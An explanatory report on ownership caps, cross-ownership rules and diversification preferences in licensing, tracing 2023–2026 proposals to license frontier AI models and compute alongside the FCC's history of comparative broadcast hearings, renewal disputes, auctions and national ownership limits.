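# Concentration limits and diversification conditions in the licensing of frontier AI models and compute

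## What concentration limits in licences are, and how they came up for frontier AI

A licence is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Doctors need one to practise, banks need one to take deposits, and television stations need one to transmit. Regulators usually ask about an applicant's competence, finances and safety record. In some industries they also ask what the applicant already owns. If it holds too much of the same industry or a related one, they may refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, or put the applicant at a disadvantage. A concentration limit is a rule that bars or restricts a licence when the applicant's holdings would exceed a stated level. A diversification preference is milder, and gives an advantage to the applicant with fewer related assets when the regulator compares several.

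Since 2023, legislators, company heads and researchers have proposed licences for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. Some would also license compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run such models. Few firms can build these models, and some of them own, or have close ties to, the data centres that others depend on. The early proposals dealt almost entirely with whether models are safe, which is a separate question from whether a licence should take account of this concentration.

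### Open licences and licences in a fixed number

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe a pattern common to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. A firm gets permission before it begins a high-risk activity, reports regularly to the government, and follows safety rules. This pattern does not limit the number of licence holders. If thirty airlines meet the standard, the regulator can license all of them.

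Other licences come in a fixed number. Sometimes the limit is physical, because two television stations on the same frequency in one city would interfere with each other. A legislature can also set the limit, for instance by permitting only three casinos in a state. If seven qualified firms want those three licences, the regulator has to turn four of them away. It can choose by drawing lots, holding an auction, or comparing the applicants on stated criteria, which is called comparative licensing.

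A limit on holdings can apply to either kind of licence, with different effects. Under an open licence, it is one more entry requirement. Each applicant passes or fails it regardless of who else has applied, and a refusal does not free a place for a rival. When the number of licences is fixed, any licence that a large firm does not get can go to another firm, so the limit determines who is in the industry as well as how big the largest firm may grow.

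### The instruments, from hard to soft

A regional government that licensed ten ferry routes would have at least six ways to stop one company from running them all, or to limit the consequences if one did. The table lists them from the harshest treatment of a large applicant to the mildest.

| Instrument | What the regulator does | Ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright bar | Refuses a whole class of applicants | No firm that already runs a ferry may apply for a new route |
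| Cap | Sets a ceiling on holdings of one kind of asset | No firm may hold more than four of the ten routes |
| Cross-ownership rule | Forbids holding two related kinds of asset at once | The owner of the harbour may not run a ferry from it |
| Set-aside | Keeps some licences for entrants or small firms | Two of the ten routes go to firms that hold none |
| Diversification preference | Gives the applicant with fewer assets an advantage | Of two applicants with equally good boats and timetables, the one with fewer routes wins |
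| Licence condition | Grants the licence and binds the holder's behaviour | The largest operator gets the route but must let rivals use its pier on equal terms |

The order is only a rough guide to what each instrument achieves. A cap of one route bars every existing operator from taking another. A preference can decide every case if the regulator gives it real weight, or none if it comes last in a list of ten criteria. Even a mild condition takes more work to enforce than a cap, because somebody has to check the pier charges every year, while a cap requires little more than counting routes when the regulator grants a licence and again when the holder sells it.

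Set-asides and preferences also work only when the number of licences is limited. A government cannot reserve licences from an unlimited supply, and it has no reason to prefer one applicant to another if it can approve both. Bars, caps, cross-ownership rules and conditions work under open licences too.

All six depend on rules about what counts as a holding. Say a ferry company has four routes, owns 30 per cent of a second company that has three, and appoints two of that company's directors. The attribution rule, which sets out which stakes, contracts and board seats count, determines whether the first company holds four routes or seven. Transfer restrictions, which limit when or to whom a holder may sell, help keep the limits effective after licences are awarded. Without one, a newcomer could win a reserved route in March and sell it to the largest operator in April.

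### Reasons for limiting what a licence holder owns

The oldest economic reason for concentration limits is competition. A firm with most of a market can raise prices or shut out rivals, and spreading licences gives customers alternatives. Media regulators also cite plurality of views, on the theory that separate owners will present different opinions and news. A third justification is resilience. If everyone relies on one operator, its accident, bankruptcy or security breach affects everyone at once. The last is to disperse political power, since the owner of a large part of an important industry can pressure the government, including the agency that licenses it.

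These reasons can point to different limits for the same firms. Two AI developers with separate owners may compete hard for customers while both train their models in one company's data centres. A regulator concerned with prices would count them as two independent firms, while a regulator concerned with a single point of failure would count them as one and look at the data centres first. Someone worried about political power would look at what the owners hold in unrelated industries. A limit is therefore hard to draft, and even harder to judge later, if it does not state its purpose.

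### Measuring concentration

The standard measure for competition is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their share alone would. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest firm absorbs the smallest, the shares become 50, 30 and 20, and the index rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. In general, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*². In this example, the increase is 2 × 40 × 10 = 800. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

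American antitrust agencies use the index to identify suspect mergers. *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 per cent of the market. The companies may rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further they exceed these thresholds. The invented merger exceeds all of them by a wide margin.

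The agencies first adopted the thresholds of 1,800 and 100 in 1982, raised both in 2010 and returned to the original figures in 2023. The Global Legal Post reports that they kept the 2023 guidelines at the start of the second Trump administration. In the FTC's announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that rewriting guidelines wholesale takes too much time and money to do often.

A calculation in the guidelines may be more useful to a licensing authority than the thresholds. Five firms of equal size give an index of 2,000, and six give 1,667. If a government issued five frontier AI licences and the firms split the market evenly, it would have created a highly concentrated market by the agencies' standard without any merger. The presumption in the guidelines concerns mergers, so it does not cover a firm that grows by winning one licence after another. That gap is one argument for putting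 a limit in the licence itself.

The index is hard to apply to frontier AI, however, because a developer may have a large share of users, a modest share of revenue and a tiny share of compute, and the result depends on which share the regulator squares. Where shares are difficult to measure, the Department of Justice allows the agencies to use a cruder method and count the significant competitors. Partial ownership is also a problem, because a calculation based only on each company's market share treats an investor and the developer it has invested in as separate competitors unless an attribution rule joins them.

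### The licensing proposals of 2023

Licensing entered the American debate about AI on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific reforms, and Altman offered three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. It would apply safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release. Independent experts would audit the results.

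Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing would be set. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers working below the threshold would not need a licence.

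The other witnesses favoured different approaches. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono, who doubted that anyone could design a workable scheme, asked whether the witnesses were thinking of something like the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters.

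Whether AI licensing follows the FDA or the FCC matters a good deal for concentration limits. The FDA can approve every drug that passes its tests, while the FCC has to choose among applicants because it assigns a limited number of frequencies. Altman did not address Hirono's comparison and replied that licensing was meant for far more powerful future systems, not the models that existed then. But his proposal follows the FDA's pattern, because any number of developers could meet its standard.

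Senator Josh Hawley asked in his opening remarks at the hearing whether AI would spread power as the printing press had, or serve "the power of the few". GeekWire (2023) reported that the discussion turned to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and that Altman acknowledged how few companies could train the leading models. He saw their small number as a reason to focus oversight on them. The scheme he described to Kennedy and Ossoff included no test of what else an applicant owned.

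Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, followed in September 2023 with an outline for legislation, which Blumenthal's office published. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would monitor AI's economic effects, including on employment. The outline set no limit on applicants' other holdings. Its only conflict-of-interest provision covers the body's own staff, to guard against capture by the industry.

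Anderljung and colleagues gave the fullest account of what such a licence might contain. Their white paper has 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not every author endorses every claim. It distinguishes deployment licences from development licences. To deploy a frontier model widely, a developer would have to show that it meets safety standards, much as a drug company does before it sells a medicine. A development licence would come earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally before releasing them, and some models may never go on general sale. A developer might therefore need adequate security and a completed risk assessment before it starts a training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that it could burden the developers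 of 2023 out of proportion to the danger.

Anderljung and colleagues went further on concentration than Altman or the senators. They acknowledged that a licensing regime could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, a claim that kept recurring in the debate over entrenchment. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, powers to intervene against abuses of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk systems. None of these remedies limits what an applicant may own. The paper left concentration to competition policy and public spending, and safety to the licence. It also noted that a government could license either the activity or the entity, which leaves room for a limit on holdings, since such a limit fits a licence for a company much more naturally than a licence for a single training run.

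Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, extended the idea to hardware. He proposed that policymakers consider requirements at three stages: the computing cluster, the training of the model and its deployment. In his example of separate licences, Microsoft would obtain one for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply first to train a model in one of them and again to release it. Smith warned that overbroad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. He did not ask whether the holder of the cluster licence should be free to own part of the firm that trains there, the kind of stake a cross-ownership rule would cover.

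These omissions reflect the papers' focus on dangerous models rather than a considered rejection of concentration limits. Under an open licence, the regulator also never has to choose between two safe applicants, so it has no need to compare their other assets. A government that wanted a diversification preference would first have to make either the licences or the compute scarce.

Industry enthusiasm for licensing faded. In May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Altman told senators that he favoured "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". But Hawley and Blumenthal continued, and in September they introduced a bill that would forbid the commercial deployment of an advanced model until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Like the 2023 proposals and the government approvals that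 followed in 2026, the bill applied its test to the model.

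## United States broadcast hearings: a preference for applicants who own less

The FCC, which Senator Hirono had raised as a possible model for AI licensing, compared rival applicants for radio and television licences from the 1940s until 1993. It always considered what each applicant already owned, and from 1965 it treated this as a primary factor. The cases show how a diversification preference can affect the choice between two qualified firms, and how incumbents, investors and buyers avoided the preference.

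### Why the FCC had to compare rivals

The Communications Act of 1934 told the FCC to grant a licence, for up to three years, if that would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress gave no rule for choosing between two applicants who both met this test. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), two companies had applied for stations that would have interfered with each other. The FCC granted one application and set the other for a later hearing. The Supreme Court called that hearing "an empty thing", because the second company could win only by persuading the agency to take back a licence it had just issued. *Comparing the Incomparable*, a 1976 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, explains that the FCC responded by hearing conflicting applications together.

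*Ashbacker* settled when the FCC had to compare applicants, but not on what criteria. In 1949 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears nearly all challenges to FCC decisions, added that the agency must weigh every relevant difference between applicants. The FCC therefore gave each applicant "preferences" and "demerits" of varying weight on each criterion and then made an overall judgment. This made it hard for ownership alone to decide a case, because a company with many stations could always point to some other respect in which it was better.

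The FCC could enforce an ownership cap by counting an applicant's stations, without the full hearing that a preference required. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the Supreme Court let the FCC reject, without a hearing, an applicant that already held more stations than the agency's rules allowed.

### The 1965 Policy Statement

For twenty years the FCC worked out its criteria case by case. It put much weight on the programmes that applicants promised, and applicants learned to promise a lot. According to *Comparing the Incomparable*, the winners in a sample of 35 hearings between 1952 and 1965 pledged an average of 31.5 per cent of their airtime to local live broadcasts but delivered 11.8 per cent. The FCC was reluctant to punish them by refusing to renew their licences. Ownership was a more practical criterion because the agency could check it on the day of the hearing.

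On 28 July 1965 the FCC set out its criteria in a Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings, reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* (1978). The statement used six factors to serve two objectives, which were to give the public the best service a station could realistically provide and to spread control of the mass media as widely as possible.

| Factor | Weight | What the FCC looked for |
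|---|---|---|
| Diversification of control | "Primary significance" | Few or no stakes in other stations, newspapers and other mass media |
| Full-time work by owners | "Substantial importance" | Owners who would run the station day to day, above all local residents |
| Proposed programmes | Only for substantial differences | Plans that showed unusual devotion to public service |
| Past broadcast record | "Substantial importance", but only if unusually good or bad | Service at stations in which the applicant's owners had taken part |
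| Efficient use of the frequency | Varied from case to case | Better engineering |
| Character | Only if the FCC opened the issue | Misconduct too slight to disqualify an applicant outright |

Diversification came first because it was both a factor and one of the two objectives. The FCC did not quantify it. A holding counted more the closer it came to full ownership and control, and the closer it was to the community the new station would serve. It also counted more if it had a large audience or circulation, covered a region or the whole country, or was important among its local media. Partial stakes and senior management posts also counted if they belonged to someone with any ownership interest in the applicant.

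If one applicant owns the only daily newspaper in the town and its rival owns a fifth of a small radio station a thousand miles away, every item on the list favours the rival. If the rival instead owns six large stations in distant cities, the list does not determine which applicant is preferred. The FCC expressly declined to rank the items, and said only that holdings in the town would "normally" matter most. Large holdings elsewhere in the state could matter more than a weekly newspaper in the town.

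According to *A New Trial for Solomon* (Petro, 1996), Commissioner Rosel Hyde expected applicants to shape themselves to fit the published criteria, which would leave the FCC deciding cases on trivial differences. Commissioner Robert E. Lee pointed out that the winner could sell the station to someone who would have lost the hearing.

### Wide ownership as an end in itself

The FCC had at first defended the preference partly on the presumption that an owner with no other stations would give more attention to the one being licensed. Wayne Coy, who chaired the agency in the early years of television, gave a different justification. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1954) quotes him from a 1951 case in which the Hearst company sought to renew its Baltimore radio licence against a competing newcomer. Hearst also owned one of Baltimore's two daily newspapers and radio stations in Milwaukee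 and Pittsburgh. The majority renewed the licence. The three cities were far apart, each had several stations, and nobody had shown that Hearst used its Baltimore newspaper and station together to harm listeners.

Coy thought that the applicant without newspapers or other stations should win unless there were overriding considerations. He argued that this preference reflected a policy of Congress that the public is best served by "as wide an ownership as possible" of the mass media, and not a belief that such an applicant was more likely to carry out its programme proposals.

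The justification for a preference affects how long it can last. If a regulator favours small owners because it expects better service from them, a large owner can answer with years of good service. Such a record doesn't answer Coy's argument, because a newspaper that runs an excellent station still controls two of its city's sources of news. But a regulator who follows Coy must sometimes accept the weaker broadcaster, and can't use evidence about programmes to judge whether the policy is working. Coy himself allowed an exception for a demonstrated record of superior service.

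In 1965 the FCC largely adopted Coy's position. It called diversification "a public good in a free society" and added that a government that limits access to the airwaves should be especially careful not to create concentration itself. It also gave little weight to broadcasting experience, reasoning that newcomers can make up for inexperience, while a high concentration of control does not correct itself.

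The preference already had some influence on FCC decisions by then. Broadcasting Telecasting reviewed seven television contests from late 1953 onwards and found that the FCC had ruled against newspaper interests in six. Ownership was not always the sole reason. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, two newspapers had forced advertisers to buy space in both, and the FCC held this practice against the applicants connected with them.

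### Two Ohio cases

The first major test of the 1965 criteria concerned channel 47 in Columbus, Ohio. Farragut Television belonged to five residents of the Washington area, who had permits for new stations in St. Paul, San Jose and St. Louis. Its rival, Peoples Broadcasting, was a subsidiary of the Nationwide insurance company and owned an AM and an FM radio station in Columbus, two more in Cleveland, and a radio and a television station in Knoxville. A hearing examiner chose Peoples. The FCC's Review Board reversed him and chose Farragut, because Peoples already had two stations in the city. The FCC then reversed the Board and gave the channel to Peoples (*In re Applications of Farragut Television Corp*, 1967).

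Two of Farragut's owners also had a minority interest in a small daytime radio station in Lancaster, New York. The FCC said in a footnote that this interest had no "decisional significance". It gave no reason, but the interest was minor by most of the 1965 measures because it was a partial stake in a station that was far from Columbus and had limited reach.

The treatment of the larger holdings was more contentious. Since other companies ran 17 stations in Columbus, the FCC thought one more for Peoples would do little harm. It also considered Farragut's three permits and gave Farragut "at most" a slight preference on diversification. Peoples earned a slight preference because one of its officers would help run the station, and a substantial one for its past service to Columbus. Together, these preferences outweighed Farragut's advantage.

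Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented. He argued that the 17 stations were less independent than they looked, because all the city's stations had only eight separate owners, seven of whom had other media outlets. He also objected that the majority had counted Peoples' ownership of local stations twice, slightly against it under diversification and then more heavily in its favor as local experience and a local record. On his account, an examiner could reach either result from the same facts. This is a serious objection to any preference of this kind, because the applicant with the most assets will usually have the most experience. If a regulator rewards both experience and independence, the two criteria will conflict in nearly every case.

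In the second case the preference decided the outcome. Three companies applied for a new AM radio licence in Lorain, Ohio. Two brothers named Koury owned 72 per cent of one applicant, Allied Broadcasting, and a third of the company that held the town's only cable television franchise. The owner of the town's only daily newspaper held the rest of the cable company. The Review Board thought Allied slightly better on service, but gave the licence to Lorain Community Broadcasting because it was clearly better on diversification.

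Allied appealed, arguing that nobody had warned it that cable would count, that a cable system only relays what others broadcast, and that this one did not yet exist. The D.C. Circuit upheld the award in *Allied Broadcasting, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970). The Policy Statement had referred to mass media in general, which the court thought covered cable as naturally as newspapers. A cable operator would have editorial power because it could make its own programmes and, if the FCC allowed it to carry distant signals, choose among them. Another of Allied's owners had cinemas in the area, and the court noted that these would have counted against the company anyway.

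The Kourys offered to give up their cable interest if they won the licence, but they made the offer only after losing. The FCC's procedures did not let an applicant improve its comparative position once the agency had set the issues for hearing. Without such a rule, applicants could keep every holding until they learned which one would prevent them from winning the licence.

The stakes in Lancaster and Lorain were both minority interests, but the FCC ignored the one in Lancaster and treated the one in Lorain as decisive. Location and local importance explain the difference reasonably well. Lorain also shows an advantage of a broad standard over a fixed list, since the FCC could count a new medium before anyone had written a rule for it. But this flexibility meant that the applicant had to guess how much weight the FCC would give an unbuilt cable system.

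### Renewal: WHDH and the reaction to it

The supply of unassigned frequencies was shrinking, so the long-term effect of the preference depended on how the FCC handled licence renewals. The FCC left renewals out of the 1965 statement. It had favoured incumbents in the Hearst case and in *Wabash Valley* (1963), and the D.C. Circuit called their advantage virtually insuperable in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971). An incumbent's ordinary record was enough to offset its weaknesses on other criteria, since a challenger could offer only promises.

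The exception was the contest for Boston's channel 5, which *The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings* (Silberberg, 1969) describes as the longest in the FCC's history. It had lasted 15 years by then and produced more than 40,000 pages of record. In 1957 the FCC chose WHDH, a radio company owned by the Boston Herald-Traveler newspaper. Two rivals had a strong preference on diversification, but the FCC decided that WHDH's radio record, local ties and experience outweighed it. Then a congressional investigation revealed that WHDH's president and one of the rivals had each met privately with the FCC's chairman while the case was open. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back. WHDH won again in 1962, but for a term of only four months, which invited new challengers.

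The 1962 decision depended on how to count competing media, a question that later divided the commissioners in *Farragut*. The majority thought diversification less important in a city with so many newspapers and stations. Newton Minow, by then the chairman, dissented, noting that one of Boston's dailies had closed since 1957 and that the Herald-Traveler's remaining competitors had only three owners.

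In January 1969 the FCC took the channel from WHDH and awarded it to a challenger, Boston Broadcasters. It found that WHDH's service was only average, which earned no credit under the 1965 approach, and that WHDH was weaker on both diversification and owners' participation in management. According to the D.C. Circuit, the FCC had never before removed an incumbent by applying comparative criteria at renewal.

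Silberberg reports that the industry saw a threat to television licences worth $3 billion. The FCC tried to calm broadcasters by explaining that WHDH was not a typical incumbent, but they went to Congress. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill under which the FCC would consider challengers only after it had refused to renew the existing licence. More than 100 representatives and 23 senators soon supported it. In Senate hearings, citizens' groups attacked the bill as racist, arguing that it would keep minorities out of station ownership in most large communities, and its progress slowed.

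The FCC then did much the same itself. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970), an incumbent that had given "substantial" service without serious deficiencies would win, however good the challenger. The FCC reasoned that nobody would invest in a good station if good service did not protect the licence. It also expected insecurity to attract opportunists who would provide the bare minimum and take what profit they could before the term ended. To discourage incumbents from improving only when challenged, the agency would ignore improvements made after a challenger had filed.

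The FCC also took diversification out of most renewal cases. It argued that a broadcaster had acquired its holdings under rules that permitted them, so it would be unfair to take away its licence because of them after years of good service. If the agency wanted to restructure the industry, it should make a general rule and give owners time to sell. This is the best argument against applying a preference at renewal, because a hearing affects only owners who happen to attract a challenger, while a rule covers everyone in the same position. But it depends on the agency adopting the rule, and until then the existing concentration remains.

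Johnson dissented again and called broadcasting perhaps the most powerful lobby in American history. The FCC had also dismissed a petition in which citizens' groups, including Black Efforts for Soul in Television, asked it to apply criteria like those of 1965 to renewals.

The 1970 policy lasted 17 months. In June 1971 the D.C. Circuit held that it violated the Communications Act as the Supreme Court had interpreted it in *Ashbacker*. A challenger could not show that its application was better if the hearing ended before anyone examined it. The court noted that nobody had filed a competing application for a television licence in more than a year. But it accepted that an incumbent's superior performance should be a "plus of major significance", which left the FCC considerable discretion.

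### Renewal expectancy after 1971

The FCC resumed full hearings, and incumbents kept winning them. Kahn observes that the agency now favoured incumbents consistently without needing a policy statement. One incumbent, RKO General, kept its Los Angeles television station against a challenger. The D.C. Circuit upheld that renewal in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. It stressed that it was not approving a return to the 1970 procedure, since this time the FCC had compared the two applicants in full.

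A dispute over a television station in Daytona Beach, Florida, settled what a full comparison between an incumbent and a challenger required. In 1976 the FCC renewed the licence of Cowles Florida Broadcasting over a challenge from Central Florida Enterprises. The D.C. Circuit set the decision aside in 1978 because the FCC had not explained how it balanced the incumbent's record against its weaknesses. The FCC renewed the licence again, and the court upheld the renewal in 1982. Under the method the court accepted, a meritorious record earned the incumbent a renewal expectancy, an advantage over challengers that grew with the quality of its service. The FCC had to weigh this expectancy against diversification and the other criteria, and could not end the hearing on the basis of the expectancy alone.

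Diversification still legally counted at renewal, but a challenger had to pay for a long hearing against an incumbent that started with the heaviest advantage. Congress ended these challenges in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Petro explains that the FCC would from then on judge a renewal application on the incumbent's own record, and rivals could no longer apply for the same licence. *Ashbacker* no longer affected renewals, because it required a comparison only where there were competing applications.

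### Resale and the holding period

Commissioner Lee's warning about sales was equally hard to answer. The Communications Act requires FCC approval for the transfer of a licence, but forbids the agency to consider whether another buyer would serve the public better. A company with no other stations could therefore win a hearing because of the diversification preference, then sell to a company with several. The FCC could reject the buyer if it failed the basic qualifications or exceeded a station cap, but could not apply the preference that had decided the hearing.

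Johnson had made a related complaint in his *Farragut* dissent. People entered broadcasting by buying a station, by applying for a channel that nobody else wanted, or by winning a comparative hearing. Only the comparative hearing tested them against the 1965 criteria, and it was so slow and expensive that it encouraged people to buy instead. Johnson asked why criteria that were relevant in one case were not relevant in the others.

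A transfer restriction gave some protection for twenty years. In 1962 the FCC, worried about the growing number of quick sales, began to require a hearing when a licensee wanted to sell within three years. The seller had to show that it had kept its programming promises or adapted them to local needs, and that it had a valid reason to leave so soon. The rule made an exception for changed circumstances beyond the seller's control.

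The FCC cut the holding period to one year in 1982. As Petro recounts, it had concluded that the market was better at moving stations to their most valuable use, and that forcing an unwilling owner to keep a failing station did not help listeners. This is a reasonable argument about service, but it does not address Coy's concern, because the buyer who values a station most may already own others nearby. By 1993 the FCC was considering a partial reversal, with extra credit for applicants who promised to keep a station for three years.

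### Nominal owners and *Bechtel*

Changes to the attribution rules created another way around the criteria. In 1984 the FCC raised the threshold for counting an ownership stake to 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for passive investors. It disregarded non-voting shareholders if they certified that they would stay out of the station's affairs. Petro points out that this applied even to a shareholder who had supplied all the money.

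Suppose a wealthy investor who owns ten stations puts up $2 million for non-voting shares in an applicant. A second person, who owns no other media, contributes almost nothing, holds all the votes and promises to manage the station full time. The FCC would consider only the second person and would give the applicant full credit on both leading factors. After a year the partners could sell the station to any buyer the FCC would approve, and the investor would take most of the profit.

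The FCC had sensible reasons for each change. Passive investment helped people with little capital, including women and minorities, to enter the industry, and a short holding period let failing stations pass to better owners. Together, however, the changes let applicants set up a suitable ownership structure that had to last only as long as the hearing, as Hyde had foreseen in 1965.

Susan Bechtel challenged the system after she applied for a new FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. She planned to hire an experienced manager rather than run the station herself, so she earned no credit for "integration," the FCC's term for owners' participation in running a station. The case also shows how unpredictable the criteria remained. An administrative law judge chose her rival Anchor Broadcasting, the Review Board chose another rival, Galaxy Communications, and the FCC then went back to Anchor.

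In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to answer Bechtel's argument that regulatory changes since 1965 had removed the basis for the integration preference. Judge Silberman's opinion described how the preference had led best friends who owned a station together to swear not to consult each other about it, and wealthy retirees to promise to move to small summer towns in Delaware where they had no connections.

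The FCC defended the policy twice without satisfying the court. It argued that owners who work at a station have stronger financial incentives, take a more active interest and know more about their community than absentee owners. In December 1993 the D.C. Circuit held the continued use of the preference "arbitrary and capricious". According to Petro, the court reasoned that an owner who could sell after a year had little long-term incentive, and that the FCC did not ask whether the buyer would work at the station. The court also found that in 28 years the agency had gathered no evidence that owner-managers provided the benefits it claimed.

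The court struck down only the integration preference and left the diversification preference in place, which fits Coy's distinction. The FCC had defended integration as a prediction about how owners would behave, so a court could ask for proof. A policy of spreading ownership for its own sake is much less exposed to that demand. But integration was so central to the hearings that the FCC could not continue them without it. In 1994 it froze all comparative cases, including at least 48 hearings already under way, and the diversification preference went out of use along with the other criteria.

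### Minority ownership

From the 1970s the FCC gave applicants extra credit under the integration preference if their minority owners would take part in running the station. This credit could decide a case, as in Selbyville, where the administrative law judge chose Anchor because its minority participation outweighed Galaxy's slightly larger coverage and recent local residence.

In *Metro Broadcasting v. FCC* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld this credit by five votes to four. The majority accepted the judgment of Congress and the FCC that more minority owners would bring more varied programmes. Five years later, in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña*, a case about road-building contracts, the Court overruled the lenient standard it had used in *Metro* and required strict scrutiny of all federal racial classifications, so a racial preference would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government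 interest. By then, *Bechtel* had removed the integration credit to which the FCC attached the minority credit.

### From hearings to auctions

The delays had become difficult to defend. Petro mentions a contest for a radio station that had gone on for more than ten years. Only three of its sixteen applicants remained, and in the meantime one applicant had died and another had divorced. After the freeze, the FCC temporarily lifted its limits on what applicants could pay one another to withdraw, and about 80 cases were settled by private payments instead of being decided on the public criteria.

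In 1992 the FCC proposed to save the comparison of applicants by replacing vague preferences with a fixed number of points for each criterion, plus a tie-breaker. This would have answered some of the complaints about unpredictability, but a points system could still have rewarded a nominal owner, and it would have had no effect once the winner sold the station.

In 1967, Johnson suggested in *Farragut* that the hearings be replaced with an auction or even a random draw among qualified applicants, which he said would be cheaper and no more arbitrary. Congress chose auctions in 1997 for competing applications to build new commercial stations.

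A diversification preference survived in the auction system as a discount. Under the FCC's broadcast auction rules, a winning bidder with no other media interests could take 35 per cent off its bid, and one with no more than three could generally take off 25 per cent. A newcomer that won with a bid of $1 million would pay $650,000. A larger company could still win by bidding enough, but bidders knew in advance how much the preference was worth. A winner that sold within five years to a buyer that did not qualify for the discount had to repay some or all of it.

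## United States broadcast ownership ceilings and how they were loosened

The FCC's fixed ceilings on what one owner could hold applied to purchases as well as new licences, unlike the diversification preference. The ceilings remained after the comparative hearings ended, but since 1996 Congress, the courts and the FCC have removed most of them.

Under a seven-station ceiling, an owner knows before applying whether the ceiling bars it from acquiring another station. The 1965 Policy Statement gave applicants less certainty. The Justice Department, defending the ownership rules in *Media General v. FCC*, argued that the FCC can apply general rules like these even-handedly and that they give the industry certainty.

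A ceiling does not account for an applicant's particular circumstances, so the FCC allowed waivers for applicants that could show why the rule should not apply to them. As an agency grants waivers more freely, its ceiling becomes more like case-by-case judgment.

### National limits on television and radio

The FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), a draft of the order abolishing the national television limit, traces that limit to 1941.

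| Year | National limit for one television owner | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations, at least 2 of them UHF | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations, with the limit to expire after six years | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations and 25 per cent of households, with no expiry date | FCC |
| 1996 | 35 per cent of households, any number of stations | Congress |
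| 2003 | 45 per cent of households | FCC |
| 2004 | 39 per cent of households | Congress |
| 2026 | No limit, from January 2027 | FCC |

Radio had similar limits, and from 1953 an owner could have at most seven AM and seven FM stations. The Supreme Court noted in *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978) that the FCC had deliberately set these limits at levels that would not force many owners to sell. The limits restrained future growth but left existing ownership largely unchanged.

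By 1984 the FCC thought that cable and the growing number of stations had made national limits unnecessary. It planned to phase them out, but changed its mind a year later because it feared a sudden restructuring of the industry. It kept the limit of twelve stations and added a limit on audience. A station limit alone would have let an owner reach a far larger audience by concentrating on big cities, while an audience limit alone would have let it buy stations in many small markets.

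When measuring a company's reach against the audience cap, the FCC counted only half the households in an ultra-high frequency (UHF) station's market, because UHF stations had a shorter reach than very high frequency (VHF) stations. Digital television removed the technical reason for this discount in 2009. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it in 2017, reasoning that it could not change the discount without reconsidering the cap. Under a cap of 39 per cent, a company with only UHF stations could reach 78 per cent of American households.

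### The 1975 newspaper rule

A national limit on stations doesn't stop the owner of a city's only newspaper from buying its only television station. For decades the FCC dealt with such cross-ownership case by case. It had even encouraged newspapers to enter broadcasting, because few other qualified applicants came forward.

In 1970 the FCC proposed to ban new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community, and to break up all existing ones within five years. Nearly 200 parties commented. In January 1975 the FCC adopted a rule that kept the ban on new combinations but required only 16 existing owners to sell either the newspaper or the station, by 1980.

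The ban covered new licences and purchases. A broadcaster that bought a local daily had to give up its station within a year or by its next renewal date, whichever came later. The FCC reasoned that each new licence should add to local diversity, because few channels were left to assign and it now had enough experienced applicants from outside the newspaper business.

Each of the 16 owners controlled a community's only daily newspaper and either its only broadcast station or its only television station. In a town with one daily, one television station and two radio stations, the newspaper's owner could not keep the television station, because the FCC did not consider radio an adequate alternative source of local news. The owner could keep one of the radio stations, because the town also had a television station.

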